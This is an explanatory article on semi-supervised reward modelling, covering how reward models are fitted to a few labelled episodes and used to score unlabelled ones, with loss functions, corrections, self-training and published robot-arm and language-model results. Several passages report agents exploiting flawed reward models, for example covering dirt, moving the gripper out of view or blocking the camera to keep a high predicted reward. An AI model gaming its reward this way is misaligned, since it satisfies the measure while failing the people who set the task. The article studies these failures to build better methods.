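# Training a reward model on labelled episodes and using it to score unlabelled ones

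## Training when only some episodes have a reward

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is the problem of training an agent by reward when the reward is available for only a small part of what the agent does. One way to solve it is to fit a model to the part that has rewards, use it to predict rewards for the rest, and train the agent on the predictions. The problem comes up wherever judging behaviour takes much more effort or money than producing or recording it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes measured by expensive medical tests.

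*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways in which machine learning systems can cause accidents, uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. At any moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes its position, what its cameras show and what is lying on the floor. It takes an *action*, such as driving forward or picking up a cup, which leads to a new state. One evening's work from start to finish is an *episode* (also called a trajectory or rollout), a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

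A *reward* is a number that measures how good a step was, and the *return*, or payoff, of an episode is the total of its rewards. Many definitions discount later rewards. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), for example, defines the return from the first step as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for finding a good policy in tasks of this kind. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The definition uses an expected sum because the same policy can, by chance, get different returns in different episodes.

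Unlike in textbook versions of the problem, a robot cleaning an office does not receive a reward at every step. The occupants want something like the satisfaction they would feel after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours, but nobody can do that for each of several thousand training episodes. Other signals are easy to check every evening, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible, but they can diverge from the real objective. For example, a robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt can earn that reward by covering the dirt up.

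### The 2016 proposal

Amodei and colleagues suggested keeping the reward that takes a lot of effort to evaluate, but evaluating it rarely. They defined semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a setting in which the agent can see its reward on only a small fraction of the timesteps or episodes but is judged on its performance in all of them. Their definition draws heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's coauthors. Suppose an evaluator inspects a robot's cleaning on 50 evenings out of 5,000. Those 50 episodes are *labelled* and the other 4,950 are *unlabelled*, but the robot is judged on how well it cleans on all 5,000.

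*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" for a different problem, in which whole environments are labelled or unlabelled. The reward is available in a few settings, and the policy must succeed in a wider range of settings where the reward is unavailable. For example, a robot might have an evaluator in one office and none in the others. In Amodei and colleagues' version, the labelled and unlabelled episodes may all come from the same office, which makes the problem easier, at least at first.

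The definition's baseline is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the 50 labelled ones, which will generally learn very slowly. Its target is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if the evaluator had inspected every evening. A useful method for using unlabelled episodes must beat the baseline, though it may fall short of the target.

The labelled episodes may be a random subset, or the agent may request the reward on the episodes or timesteps where it would be most useful for learning. Amodei and colleagues thought the second case more interesting, and wanted the agent to use few requests and little training time. When labels are expensive, a method that needs more episodes but fewer labels can cost less overall. Suppose each episode costs one unit and each label costs 1,000, so that N episodes and F labels cost N + 1000F. Labelling all 5,000 evenings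 then costs 5,005,000 units, while a robot that needs 20,000 evenings to become equally good, but only 50 labels, costs 70,000. Krueger and colleagues include the cost of labels in the agent's objective, which is total reward minus total query cost. Total reward includes the rewards that the agent did not pay to observe.

Amodei and colleagues listed several ways of using the unlabelled episodes:

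- **Predict the reward.** Train a model to predict reward from the state, per timestep or per episode, and use it to estimate the payoff of unlabelled episodes, with some weighting or uncertainty estimate because a predicted reward deserves less confidence than a known one.
- **Learn the predictor faster.** Combine the model with standard semi-supervised or active learning. The agent might, for example, identify salient events and request the reward attached to them.
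- **Improve the value estimates.** Use the transitions in unlabelled episodes for more accurate Bellman updates, which correct the estimated long-run worth of a state by the estimate for the state that followed it.
- **Improve a model of the environment.** Use the same transitions to learn what each action leads to.

Signals that are easier to obtain are also useful in this scheme. From a few detailed evaluations, the robot could learn that a "yes" to "is the room clean?" is a good approximation to the evaluator's verdict, and later that a check for visible dirt is an approximation that takes even less effort. It would also have to learn when each approximation holds. The robot then treats visible dirt as evidence about the reward and learns from the labels how good that evidence is, whereas a designer who makes visible dirt the reward assumes that it is reliable. Amodei and colleagues proposed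 this as a research direction and suggested a modest test, in which an agent should be able to learn Atari video games from a small number of direct reward signals, relying almost entirely on the score displayed on the screen.

### Fit, score, train

The idea of predicting the reward turns into a procedure of three steps, which Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, set out for a log of recorded episodes without rewards:

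1. Fit a function R to a small amount of supervision, so that R(s) predicts the reward in state s. This function is the *reward model*.
2. Apply R to every episode in the log, so that each step carries a predicted reward.
3. Run reinforcement learning on the log, with the predicted rewards in place of true ones.

For the office, the first step might be to train a neural network on the camera recordings and verdicts from the 50 inspected evenings, so that it turns an image into a number. (How a verdict on a whole evening can train a model of single steps is a separate question about label types.) The network then scores the other 4,950 evenings, and the robot's new policy is trained on all 5,000. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also divides the problem of building agents that behave as their users intend into two parts, one of which is learning a reward function from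 the user's feedback.

This method can score more episodes without giving the evaluator more work. But the evaluator takes no part in the third step, and the learning algorithm treats R's wrong predictions as if they were true rewards. The policy therefore depends on how accurate R is on episodes that nobody has judged.

Konyushkova and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated robot arm that had four tasks, which were to put an object into a box, insert an object, slide an object, and stack a banana. Each task had a log of about 8,000 episodes, half of them available for fitting the reward model. Because the simulator computes true rewards, they could hide these, train a policy on predicted rewards, and compare it with a policy trained on the true rewards, which served as an upper bound. With step-by-step labels on only 16 to 47 successful episodes, depending on the task, the policies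 came close to that bound, but only if the reward model was also fitted to unlabelled episodes, provisionally treated as having zero reward. Reward models fitted to the labelled episodes alone produced policies of uneven quality, some no better than plain imitation.

This is near the target of 2016, but the headline numbers exclude a further 59 to 101 episodes per task that Konyushkova and colleagues annotated to choose among candidate reward models. Including those, each task used roughly 95 to 117 annotated episodes, still under 1.5 per cent of the log.

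### A fixed log or a stream of new episodes

In the arm experiments, the log was complete before training began. This is *offline* reinforcement learning, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues define in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. In *online* reinforcement learning, the policy acts while it is learning, the reward model scores the new episodes, and training continues on them. Offline training suits fields such as healthcare and driving, where letting a half-trained policy act is expensive or dangerous.

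*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that two terms related to offline reinforcement learning cause confusion. *Off-policy* methods can learn from data produced by any policy, but they often keep collecting more. *Batch* reinforcement learning sometimes means offline reinforcement learning and sometimes means collecting data in rounds.

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) reports the most substantial offline case with a physical robot. The log held about 37,900 episodes, or 193 hours, of a robot arm handling coloured objects under the control of human operators, random scripts and earlier policies. Annotators drew a curve of progress over time for 894 episodes (2.4 per cent of the log) for the task of lifting a green object, and for 1,201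 episodes (3.2 per cent) for stacking green on red. A reward model fitted to these curves scored the remaining episodes. On the real robot, with familiar objects, the resulting policies lifted successfully in 80 per cent of trials and stacked successfully in 60 per cent. These percentages are rough because each test condition had only ten starting positions.

Cabi and colleagues also tested how much the policies gained from most of the log, which had been recorded for other purposes and scored by the reward models. They kept the reward models fixed and retrained each policy on only the episodes from its own task, about 8,500 for lifting and 10,300 for stacking. With familiar objects, both success rates fell to zero.

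That project was not entirely offline, however, because the team labelled new episodes between its offline training runs. Early reward models gave high scores to some undesired behaviour, and the policies exploited this. The team ran the policies on the robot, annotated the episodes that showed this behaviour, refitted the reward model and trained the policies again, typically two or three times per task.

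The same team also trained a policy fully online to insert a USB key into a computer port. The policy started from scratch with no historical data, and a human operator refined the reward model during training. With 100 annotated demonstrations at the start and about 65 more annotations along the way, the average success rate over three repetitions passed 80 per cent within eight hours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had earlier trained agents online on Atari games and simulated locomotion in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using human feedback on less than one per cent of the agents' interactions. Their evaluators compared pairs of short clips instead of assigning rewards.

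When the episodes come from a fixed log, the designer knows which ones the reward model will have to score and can choose some of them to label. In online training, the episodes it has to score change each time the policy improves.

### Neighbouring methods

Imitation also trains a policy from recorded episodes without a reward at every step. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each state. It needs consistent demonstrations of the task done well, and the resulting policy generally cannot outperform the demonstrator, as Cabi and colleagues note. A reward model can learn from failed episodes as well as successful ones, because the labels distinguish them, and it can identify the useful parts of episodes recorded for other tasks. In the arm experiments of Konyushkova and colleagues, behavioural cloning on between 181 and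 371 demonstrations per task reached only one to two thirds of the score achievable with true rewards. Their better reward models, which used the same demonstrations as their only labels, closed much of the gap.

Unlabelled episodes are useful even without predicted rewards, because they show what each action leads to. Krueger and colleagues observe that an agent can learn these dynamics without requesting any labels, and that it is sometimes best to do so first and request rewards afterwards, where they matter. The agent still needs rewards to learn which outcomes are good. For example, a robot may predict perfectly that a sheet of paper will end up in the bin without having any information on whether the paper was rubbish. A system can fit both a dynamics model and a reward model to the same log.

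A reward model is easier to mistake for a value function. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. When the cleaning robot opens the supply cupboard to take out a mop, the reward for that step is zero, since nothing is any cleaner, but the value is high, since cleaning usually follows. Value changes as the policy improves. Reward, in this sense, depends on the task, so the same reward model can be used for successive policies. If the model instead gives the open cupboard a positive reward because the robot usually opens it on evenings when it cleans well, a policy can collect that reward all night by standing there. The similarity between reward models and value functions also has a practical benefit, because many reinforcement learning algorithms already fit estimators much like reward predictors. Amodei and colleagues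 took this as a sign that the approach was feasible.

Some recent work on language models scores unlabelled data without fitting a reward model. An episode here is one written answer to a question, and the label is the known correct answer. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on mathematics problems, only some of which had known answers. For the others, the model wrote several solutions, and a solution earned reward if it agreed with the majority. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking factual claims, uses a similar substitute for three of its seven reward terms, which cannot be computed in the usual way on unlabelled claims.

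Such a rule needs no fitting, but it measures agreement, so when the majority is wrong, training reinforces the error. Yang and colleagues added 3,000 unlabelled questions to 1,000 labelled ones, using a related reward for the model's confidence. This raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points over training on the labelled questions alone. The gain rose to 3.2 points when they kept only the unlabelled questions where the model's rate of agreement changed during training much as its success rate did on the labelled ones.

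## What a label says, and how a predictor is fitted to it

The evaluator in the office example inspects the result of a whole evening, but the reward model has to produce a number for every step. A *loss function* connects the two by measuring how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the average loss. Different types of label need different losses because they carry different amounts of information about single steps.

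### Labels on single steps

The simplest label is a number for one step. If the true reward in state s is r and the model predicts R(s), the usual loss is the squared error, (R(s) − r)². A prediction of 0.5 for a step worth 0.8 has a loss of 0.09. If the model cannot distinguish two states labelled 0.4 and 0.8, predicting the average label, 0.6, for both minimizes the squared error.

In many tasks the reward is 1 at steps where the task is solved and 0 everywhere else. Predicting it is a classification problem, and R(s) is the model's probability that the step is a success. Konyushkova and colleagues fit the model to these labels by minimizing the *cross-entropy*, −r log R(s) − (1 − r) log(1 − R(s)). For a successful step this reduces to −log R(s), which is about 0.1 if the model gives success a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Confident mistakes increase the cross-entropy far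 more than hesitant ones.

Both losses constrain the model directly at every labelled step. An episode of 400 steps supplies 400 constraints, although neighbouring steps look so alike that they are worth much less than 400 independent ones. The drawback is that somebody has to judge each step.

### Reward curves drawn by hand

Cabi and colleagues reduce this work with a technique they call *reward sketching*. The annotator moves through the video of an episode while drawing a curve of the robot's progress between 0 and 1. A band at the top is for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. One person can annotate hundreds of frames per minute this way.

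Squared error on the height of the curve would be the obvious loss. Cabi and colleagues decided against it because their annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others, but were often inconsistent about the overall scale. One annotator might draw a firm grasp at 0.5 and another at 0.7. The team therefore trained the model to reproduce the order of frames within an episode. Take two frames x and y, where the curve is more than 0.2 higher at y. The ranking loss is

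max(0, R(x) − R(y) + 0.1),

which is zero once the model scores y at least 0.1 above x. If the curve rises from 0.3 to 0.6 while the predictions rise only from 0.45 to 0.50, the loss is 0.05. Pairs of frames whose heights differ by less than 0.2 contribute nothing, so small wobbles in the line have no effect.

The ranking loss doesn't fix the level of the scores. Adding 5 to every prediction in an episode changes no ranking, so the best frame of a failed episode could score as highly as a real success. A second loss therefore sets limits on the predictions. Frames whose drawn reward is above 0.85 count as successes and should have a predicted reward of at least 0.9, while frames whose drawn reward is below 0.85 should have a predicted reward of at most 0.7. The loss is the amount by which a prediction misses its limit, and it has ten times the weight of the ranking loss.

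The two losses together have six numbers to set by hand. A conference reviewer of Cabi and colleagues' paper thought this was too many and suggested using only the order of each pair, without a required difference. Sketching also requires people to compare two moments reliably. People can usually do this when a robot is moving objects, but Cabi and colleagues expected it to be hard for tasks where speed matters or the motion is cyclic, as in walking, since no frame of a steady walk is further along than another.

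### Totals, and what they leave open

An evaluator who gives one number to a whole episode supplies much less information. For an episode of T steps with a total of G, the natural loss is the squared error on the sum of the predicted step rewards:

(R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_T) − G)².

If the predictions sum to 7 and the label is 10, the loss is 9, and it pushes the predictions for all the steps up equally, because the label doesn't show which were too low. The model can still learn which steps matter from differences between episodes. If evenings when the robot empties the bins have labels 3 higher than otherwise similar evenings, the loss is smallest when the model predicts a reward of 3 for emptying the bins.

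This only works if the events occur separately often enough. Suppose that a robot can open a door and press a light switch, and that every labelled success contains both events and has a total reward of 10. If opening the door earns d and pressing the switch earns p, all the labels together give only one equation, d + p = 10. Many pairs of values satisfy it, including d = 10 and p = 0, d = 0 and p = 10, and d = 12 and p = −2. The labels therefore don't determine the reward for an unlabelled episode in which the robot only presses the switch. Labelling more episodes that contain both events would only repeat the equation.

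The fitted model will give that episode a score anyway. Suppose the model has one parameter per event, both starting at zero, and is fitted by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Both parameters then grow by the same amount at each step and stop at 5. In a neural network, how the score is split between the two events depends on the architecture, the starting values and which event is easier to recognise in an image, all of which are unrelated to what the evaluator wanted. If only the door mattered, a policy trained on the two-parameter model's scores could score 5 for every press of the switch and leave the door shut.

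One labelled episode with a single event is enough to determine both values. If an episode with only the light switch press has a total of 0, then p = 0 and d = 10, which gives the totals for all the unlabelled episodes with either event. This assumes that the evaluator's total is a sum of separate rewards. If the switch is only worth pressing once the door is open, an episode with only the door opening may also have a total of 0, and then no pair of values fits all three labels. The model would need a reward for pressing the switch that depends on whether the door is open.

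Even when events do vary independently, totals have a statistical cost, since one number has to inform the predictions for many steps.

### Verdicts of success or failure

The label for an episode may be a single verdict of success or failure. If an episode counts as a success when at least one of its steps has a reward of 1, a failure label is much more informative than a success label. Failure implies that every step had a reward of 0, whereas success doesn't show which steps had a reward of 1.

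If the model treats the steps as independent, its probability that an episode contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − R(s₁))(1 − R(s₂)) … (1 − R(s_T)),

and the cross-entropy can compare this number with the verdict. Researchers call problems of this form *multiple-instance learning*, because the labels belong to groups and the model has to work out which members of each group are responsible. The loss for a successful episode reaches its minimum as soon as any one step has a probability of 1. If the arm reaches for the box in every success, the model may therefore mark the reach as the success instead of the moment when the box is in place. Labelled failures in which the arm also reached for the box would rule this out.

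Projects often have no labelled failures. A project may have some demonstrations, which are successes by construction, and a large log of unlabelled episodes. The crudest approach gives a reward of 1 to every step of the demonstrations and 0 to every step of the unlabelled episodes. SQIL, an imitation method for online training, uses a similar rule without fitting a reward model.

The rule produces wrong labels in both directions. The early steps of a demonstration get a 1 before the robot has achieved anything, and successful steps in the log get a 0. A flexible network can reproduce these labels almost perfectly by memorising the demonstrations, perhaps from the lighting or the position of an irrelevant object. It then scores the successful steps in the log at zero, although those are the most important steps for a reward model to find.

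### Correcting for successes among the unlabelled episodes

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2020) treats the log as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. It uses a correction from *positive-unlabelled learning*, which trains a classifier from positive and unlabelled examples.

Let η be the proportion of successes in the unlabelled data. With complete labels, the average loss would be η times the loss on successes plus (1 − η) times the loss on failures. The demonstrations provide an estimate of the first part, but nobody has identified the failures. Three averages are available, however:

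- A is the loss on the demonstrations when their label is "success".
- B is the loss on the demonstrations when their label is "failure".
- C is the loss on the unlabelled data when their label is "failure".

Let F be the missing average, the loss on true failures when their label is "failure". Because the unlabelled data are a mixture, C = ηB + (1 − η)F. Rearranging gives (1 − η)F = C − ηB, so the complete loss is

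ηA + C − ηB,

which requires no labelled failures. For example, suppose that a quarter of the unlabelled data are successes, C is 0.9 and B is 2.4. Then C − ηB is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the average loss on true failures is 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4. The other 0.6 came from penalising the model for recognising successes, and the correction removes it.

This formula fails with neural networks because its estimate of the loss on true failures can become negative, which is impossible for the loss itself. If the network memorises the demonstrations and gives them a success probability extremely close to 1, B becomes very large, and the total loss keeps falling although the network has learned nothing about failures. Xu and Denil use a fix from earlier work by Kiryo and colleagues, which replaces C − ηB with max(−β, C − ηB), where β is a small tolerance. When the estimate for a training batch falls below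 −β, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorisation.

The correction assumes that η is known and that the demonstrations are typical of the successes in the unlabelled data. The first assumption is hard to meet in reinforcement learning, since the proportion of successes rises as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept η constant and chose its value by trial. In a simulated task of lifting an object, low values produced a classifier that labelled everything a failure, high values produced one that labelled everything a success, and 0.5 gave the best policy. The second assumption is doubtful when people recorded the demonstrations but scripts or half-trained policies produced the unlabelled data, because the successes in the two sets may look different.

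Xu and Denil applied the correction to two problems. The first was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's states from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for states that the classifier attributes to the expert. Once the agent becomes competent, only irrelevant details distinguish the two, and the classifier starts to give good behaviour a low reward. Treating the agent's episodes as unlabelled instead of as failures reduced this problem. During training on the lifting task, the ordinary classifier recognised fewer and fewer unseen demonstrations, while the corrected one continued to recognise all of them. The corrected agents learned faster and came close to the expert on lifting. They still overfitted to some extent, and their performance on the arm tasks tended to level off and eventually decline.

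In the second problem, the labels were numerical rewards for the steps of 50 episodes, or 200 for the harder block-stacking task. Xu and Denil fitted an ordinary reward model to these labels, then trained a separate classifier to estimate where that model was reliable. They trained the classifier with the annotated states as positive examples and the agent's new states as unlabelled examples. They set the predicted reward to zero for any state classified as unreliable.

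Without this classifier, the agents exploited errors in the reward model. In lifting, the arm moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the model kept predicting a high reward after the object had fallen. In stacking, the arm blocked the camera. The corrected classifier suppressed these rewards. The resulting policies performed about as well in lifting as policies trained on true rewards, and they reached optimal performance in stacking. A classifier that treated all the agent's states as unreliable did well at first and then deteriorated. These results are averages over five runs in simulation. The annotated episodes came from every stage of training of a policy that had access to the true reward, and a project just starting to collect labels would usually not have such a varied set.

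### From demonstrations to a policy

Xu and Denil's agents collected new episodes as they trained. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) uses the same correction on a fixed log. Its method, offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), fits a reward model to demonstrations and unlabelled episodes, scores all the episodes, and trains a policy offline. To discourage memorisation, the team randomly altered the training images and fitted the reward model to only half of the unlabelled episodes, but trained the policy on all of them.

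The ORIL experiments used four simulated tasks with a robot arm. Each log held 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful, and between 161 and 298 of the successes served as demonstrations. A policy earns 1 for each step at which the task is solved, up to a maximum of 400. The table gives the average return over three runs. Both reward models in the table include the measures against memorisation, and one also includes the positive-unlabelled correction.

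| Task | Behavioural cloning of demonstrations | Fixed rewards of 1 and 0 | Reward model, no correction | Reward model with correction | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 180 | 302 | 303 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 139 | 100 | 241 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 58 | 173 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 129 | 208 | 232 | 257 | 300 |

On insertion and slide, most of the improvement over fixed rewards came from fitting a reward model, even without the positive-unlabelled correction. The correction added a further 19 points on insertion, 41 on slide and 25 on the banana task. It added almost nothing on the box task, where fixed rewards already worked. Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the episodes were successes, so η was more a tuning parameter than an estimate of the real proportion. They also tried a different correction, which discourages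 the model from distinguishing demonstrations by their first ten frames. It did slightly better than the positive-unlabelled correction on insertion and slide but much worse on the banana task, where its return was 178.

With the demonstrations held constant, adding unlabelled episodes generally improved ORIL's policies, and ORIL was less sensitive than cloning to the quality of those episodes. On four tasks from a standard set of simulated control problems, Żołna and colleagues doubled the log by adding episodes from poor policies. ORIL's scores changed by +10 to −27 per cent, while the scores from cloning the whole log fell by 20 to 37 per cent. Across all nine control tasks, with 1 to 53 demonstrations each, ORIL beat cloning on five, roughly matched it on three and did worse on one.

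### Step labels and episode labels on the same arm

Konyushkova and colleagues compared step labels with episode labels in their arm experiments on the same four tasks. The reward model's inputs were two small camera images and the arm's joint readings. An episode ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, or after 400 steps. In the experiments with episode labels, the team selected each successful episode as a demonstration with a probability of 1 in 16. In those with step labels, the probability was 1 in 128, and the demonstrations included a reward for every step. The team used the validation episodes in the table to choose among reward models.

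| Task | Episodes with a success label | Episodes with step labels | Validation episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 181 | 28 | 89 |
| Insertion | 199 | 16 | 101 |
| Slide | 206 | 19 | 76 |
| Stack banana | 371 | 47 | 59 |

For episode labels, the team proposed labelling each step of a demonstration by when it occurs. The arm solves the task towards the end of a demonstration, so every step before a chosen time t₀ gets a 0 and every later step gets a 1. Unlabelled episodes get 0 throughout, as before. All demonstrations of a task share the same t₀, so the labels are still only roughly right.

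A second stage refines them by *self-training*, in which a model's predictions become labels for the next round of fitting. If one model scored its own training data, it would largely return the labels that it had memorised. Konyushkova and colleagues therefore cross-apply two models:

1. Split the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes at random into halves A and B.
2. Fit one reward model to each half, using the rough labels.
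3. Score half A with the model from B, and half B with the model from A.
4. Fit new models to these scores, and repeat several times.

Suppose an unlabelled episode in half B contains a success. Its rough label is 0, but the model trained on half A was trained without that label. If the successful steps resemble the ends of A's demonstrations, the model gives them a high score, and the next model for B learns from that score instead of the 0.

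Among the methods with episode labels, fixed rewards of 1 and 0 worked well on the box task but did worse than behavioural cloning on insertion and slide. The team adapted ORIL to fit the reward model before training the policy, and this version did considerably better than behavioural cloning. Policies trained with the refined time-based models were consistently among the best and in several cases came close to those trained on true rewards.

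With step labels, the reward models that also learned from unlabelled episodes performed about as well with the original number of labelled episodes as with eight times that number. A model fitted to the step labels alone improved with more labels but seldom performed as well as those models.

The best method for each type of label produced similarly good policies, but step labels required 6 to 12 times fewer episodes. Konyushkova and colleagues concluded that a project with 200 to 300 demonstrations does not need step labels, and that detailed labels can compensate for having only 20 to 50.

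However, the methods that nominally used only episode labels also depended on step labels, because the validation set was used to measure how well a model distinguished successful *steps* from failed ones. On every task, the validation episodes outnumbered the episodes that the step-label methods used for fitting. The choice of t₀ also depended on step labels. The published learning curves show the best of the policies trained with the top reward model on each of three quality measures. A team that had only episode labels would have to choose its model some other way and might do worse. Refinement makes this less of a problem, because after several rounds even the less promising reward models led to good policies.

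#### How accurate the reward model had to be

Accuracy was a poor measure of the reward models because most steps are failures, so a model that never predicts success is usually right. Konyushkova and colleagues instead measured *precision*, the fraction of steps predicted as successes that are successes. They also used two measures that combine precision with the fraction of actual successes that the model correctly identifies.

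All three measures correlated only loosely with the return of the trained policy. Very high scores reliably went with good policies, but low scores were less informative. On the insertion task, some ORIL reward models that classified steps badly still trained useful policies. The measures also could not predict which of several middling models would train the best policy.

This tolerance for errors depended on the learning algorithm. The main experiments used critic-regularised regression (CRR), as ORIL does. CRR fits a *critic*, which estimates an action's long-run value from the predicted rewards, and then trains the policy to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. The alternative, D4PG, also fits a critic but adjusts the policy towards the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not it is in the log. With true rewards, D4PG was less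 efficient than CRR but got reasonable scores on two tasks and some reward on the other two. With the learned rewards on which CRR did well, D4PG failed on all four.

Konyushkova and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation, which they did not test. In CRR, a wrong reward can only change which logged actions the policy imitates, whereas in D4PG it can draw the policy towards actions that appear nowhere in the data. Żołna and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained D4PG offline with a GAIL-style reward and got returns close to zero. But learned rewards do not always make this kind of algorithm fail. Cabi and colleagues used one much like D4PG on their physical robot, with rewards fitted to hand-drawn curves and corrected over several rounds of annotation.

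### Self-training with language models

For language models, the typical label records which of two answers to a prompt a person preferred. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, start from a small set of labelled pairs and a large set of unlabelled ones. The reward model reads a prompt with two answers and gives a probability that the first is better. Each round of their method has three steps:

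1. The current model chooses the better answer in every unlabelled pair.
2. The method keeps only the choices in which the model's confidence is at least 0.8.
3. The model trains on these choices together with all the original labels.

The threshold is essential because a model that trains on all of its own choices learns nothing new. Keeping the original labels in every round also matters because they do not depend on the model's current predictions. Yang and colleagues include labelled mathematics problems in their training for the same reason.

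He et al. began with about 700,000 labelled pairs and hid most of the labels. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers, where guessing gives about 50 per cent. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 68.8 per cent after training on a sixteenth of the labels, and 84.2 per cent after three rounds of self-training. With all the labels it scored 86.2 per cent. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a quarter of the labels went from 52.4 to 62.5 per cent, and scored 65.8 per cent with all of them. Self-training closed almost nine tenths of the gap between partial and full labelling for Llama, and about three quarters for Gemma.

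The better reward model also led to a better policy. He et al. labelled the same data with the Gemma reward model from before and after self-training, then trained a raw Gemma model on each set of labels. On a conversation test judged by GPT-4, the raw model scored 1.41, the policy trained on the earlier labels scored 1.76, and the policy trained on the later labels scored 2.29. All three scores are very low on a ten-point scale, so the test shows an improvement in a weak model but gives little evidence about stronger ones.

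Average gains can hide losses on particular kinds of question. He and colleagues trained PairRM, a small existing reward model, without any further labels. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 89 per cent on safety questions but fell from 53 to 43 per cent on difficult chat questions. They suspect that the benchmark's ordinary chat questions favour longer answers and its difficult ones favour simpler answers. They also warn that if the first model is poor, its confident choices will often be wrong, and the model will learn those errors in later rounds. Their unlabelled pairs came from the same collection of datasets as the labelled ones, which favoured the method.

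Later methods have mostly changed which predictions become labels or how the model uses them. *LEASE* (2024), a method for offline reinforcement learning from preferences, uses a prediction as a label only if it has low uncertainty as well as high confidence. According to the paper, this selection could narrow the range of the training data and so make the reward model less accurate. The examples that pass the filter tend to be ones the model already handles well.

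Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, apply self-training to games and robot tasks where nearly every step has a reward of zero. When its confidence is above a threshold, their model assigns some of these steps a non-zero reward that the agent has already received elsewhere. It also has to give consistent predictions for slightly and heavily altered versions of the same state. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent's best score was nearly twice that of a method that learned without the additional predictions. The evidence is thin because it comes from five runs and uses the highest score reached so far, which can never go down. The zeros in these games are true rewards, and replacing them gives the agent more frequent guidance, whereas the reward models for the robot arm were meant to estimate rewards that nobody had observed.

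*GRAM* (2025) uses unlabelled data to give a reward model general knowledge that it can later adapt to particular tasks. Its successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), uses self-training to improve the reasoning of reward models that generate text. Konyushkova and colleagues had already applied self-training to reward models in 2020, and He and colleagues in 2024, although *GRAM-R²* describes itself as the first to do so, to its authors' knowledge.

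Preferences, like episode totals, don't fully determine the scores. In the standard model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers one answer to a prompt over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, so the labels never determine how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. The preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on the first prompt, and 1 and 0 on the second. Both comparisons are correct, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the preferred answer to the second.

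He and colleagues could ignore this offset because their unlabelled data also came in pairs. Xu and colleagues wanted to use single answers and predict each user's opinion of them, so they needed a threshold that means the same thing for every prompt. Their method adds a penalty that pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. In the example, both pairs become 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of zero separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The method then estimates, for each user, the probability that an answer with a given score is a preferred one, and trains on the single answers for which this probability is very high or very low.

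On a benchmark of real conversations with chatbots, this method was 83.0 per cent accurate for users in the training data and 81.0 per cent for new ones. The best competing method, which had the same labels but no unlabelled answers, reached 81.3 and 78.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with earlier self-training methods, arguing that those learn a single preference for everyone. Centring the scores is also an assumption that the labels cannot confirm. If both answers to a prompt are bad, the penalty still pushes the better one above zero, so it can count as a good answer.

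## Estimating the payoff of unlabelled episodes

The simplest use of a fitted reward model is to estimate how well a policy performs. Suppose that the cleaning robot has worked for 1,000 evenings under one policy, and that an evaluator has inspected 100 of them. For each evening, let Y be the true return and f the return that the reward model predicts, which is the sum of its step scores if it scores single steps. There are three ways to estimate the policy's average return:

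- **Labels only.** Average Y over the 100 labelled episodes and ignore the rest.
- **Plug-in.** Average f over all 1,000 episodes, as if the predictions were true returns.
- **Corrected.** Average f over all 1,000 episodes, then add the average of Y − f over the 100 labelled ones.

The labels-only estimate is right on average but imprecise, because it uses few episodes. The plug-in estimate uses every episode, but it contains the model's average error, which scoring more unlabelled episodes doesn't reduce. The corrected estimate uses the labels to measure and remove this error. It is right on average however bad the model is, because the expected prediction cancels: E[f] + E[Y − f] = E[Y].

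In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) turned this correction into a general method that also covers medians and regression coefficients. They note that survey statisticians already knew the formula for averages as the difference estimator.

### A worked example

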